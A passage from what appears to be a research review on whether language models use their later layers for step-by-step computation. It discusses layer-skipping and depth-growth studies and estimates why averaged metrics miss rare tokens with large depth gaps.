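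*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) compared one repetition with eight in a model that can repeat blocks of layers. The loss differed by 1.43 nats, but nearly half of this difference was not an effect of depth. Part of that half came from giving the output layer a residual stream with unfamiliar statistics. The extra repetitions within a block accounted for −2.8% of the difference, so they made predictions slightly worse. This model was undertrained, and another model, trained with varying numbers of repetitions, behaved very differently. Still, the result shows that a drop in performance after removing layers is not enough to establish that the model needed the extra steps.

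### Training can change how a model uses its depth

Csordás and colleagues found clearer signs of step-by-step computation in two small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic. One was an ordinary transformer with 244 million parameters, and the other was MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers. Both used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The researchers judged this from only four examples, but it shows that the usual training method can produce models that compute this way.

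The ordinary transformer used more of its layers when it was trained to predict only the answers, and not the random numbers in the questions as well. A general language model has to predict every token, including many that no calculation could determine, and may use much of its depth to get the probabilities of those tokens right.

Fine-tuning did not have the same effect. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, and its later layers seemed to become more important. But on individual problems, the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

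Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, grew models to 1.7 billion parameters by starting with four layers and repeatedly copying a block into the middle during training. The grown models had the same architecture as an ordinary model and nearly the same loss, but higher depth scores. Their accuracy on simple reasoning puzzles kept rising up to the last layer, while the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18. On a broader set of such puzzles, the best grown model scored 47.3%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary model.

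Low use of the later layers is thus partly a result of training. But the depth score doesn't reliably predict reasoning ability. Kapl and colleagues also tested a method that reduces the scale of inputs to later layers. The model using this method had a lower depth score than the ordinary model but scored higher on the same puzzles, at 44.4%.

### Can these results rule out composition on rare tokens?

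A depth-gap search looks for unusual tokens, and the studies above sample too few tokens to catch them or average over too many to see them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 400 tokens per million show a large depth gap, and that the ten GSM8K problems contain 1,500 tokens. The chance that they include at least one such token is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{1500} \approx 45\%.$$

If only a tenth of those tokens share the pattern a researcher wants to explain, the chance falls to about 6%. Taking the maximum effect, as Csordás and colleagues did in the skipping test, helps only if the relevant token is in the sample.

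The two million tokens used by Liu and colleagues would include about 800 tokens with a large gap. But these make up only 0.04% of the sample, and nothing guarantees that they would form a separate cluster. They would also be nearly invisible in the average loss. If the deeper model gains 2.5 nats on each, they change the average by

$$0.0004 \times 2.5 = 0.001 \text{ nats}.$$

The fit to the Chinchilla data has a typical error of 0.4%, or about 0.01 nats for a loss of 2.5 nats, which is ten times the combined effect of all the rare tokens.

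The averages make it unlikely that a typical token in these models depends on a chain running through all 80 layers, and they suggest that a randomly chosen depth gap will often come from refinement. But they can't rule out composition on the tokens that a search would select.

Testing those tokens requires a measure for each one. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses a simple one, the layer at which a token's prediction becomes close to the final prediction. It counts a token as "deep-thinking" if this happens in the last part of the network, and calculates the share of such tokens in a text. The individual values are more useful than the share when searching for depth gaps. They can only suggest candidates, because late layers could still be refining a prediction rather than building on earlier results.

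The skipping test could then compare these candidates with ordinary tokens that the deeper model predicts with about the same probability. The test should include the position where the model predicts the token, since a chain of lookups may happen entirely there. Patching individual heads with activations from a closely matched prompt would be better than skipping whole layers, because it keeps the inputs closer to normal and can detect a dependence that makes up only a small part of a layer's output.
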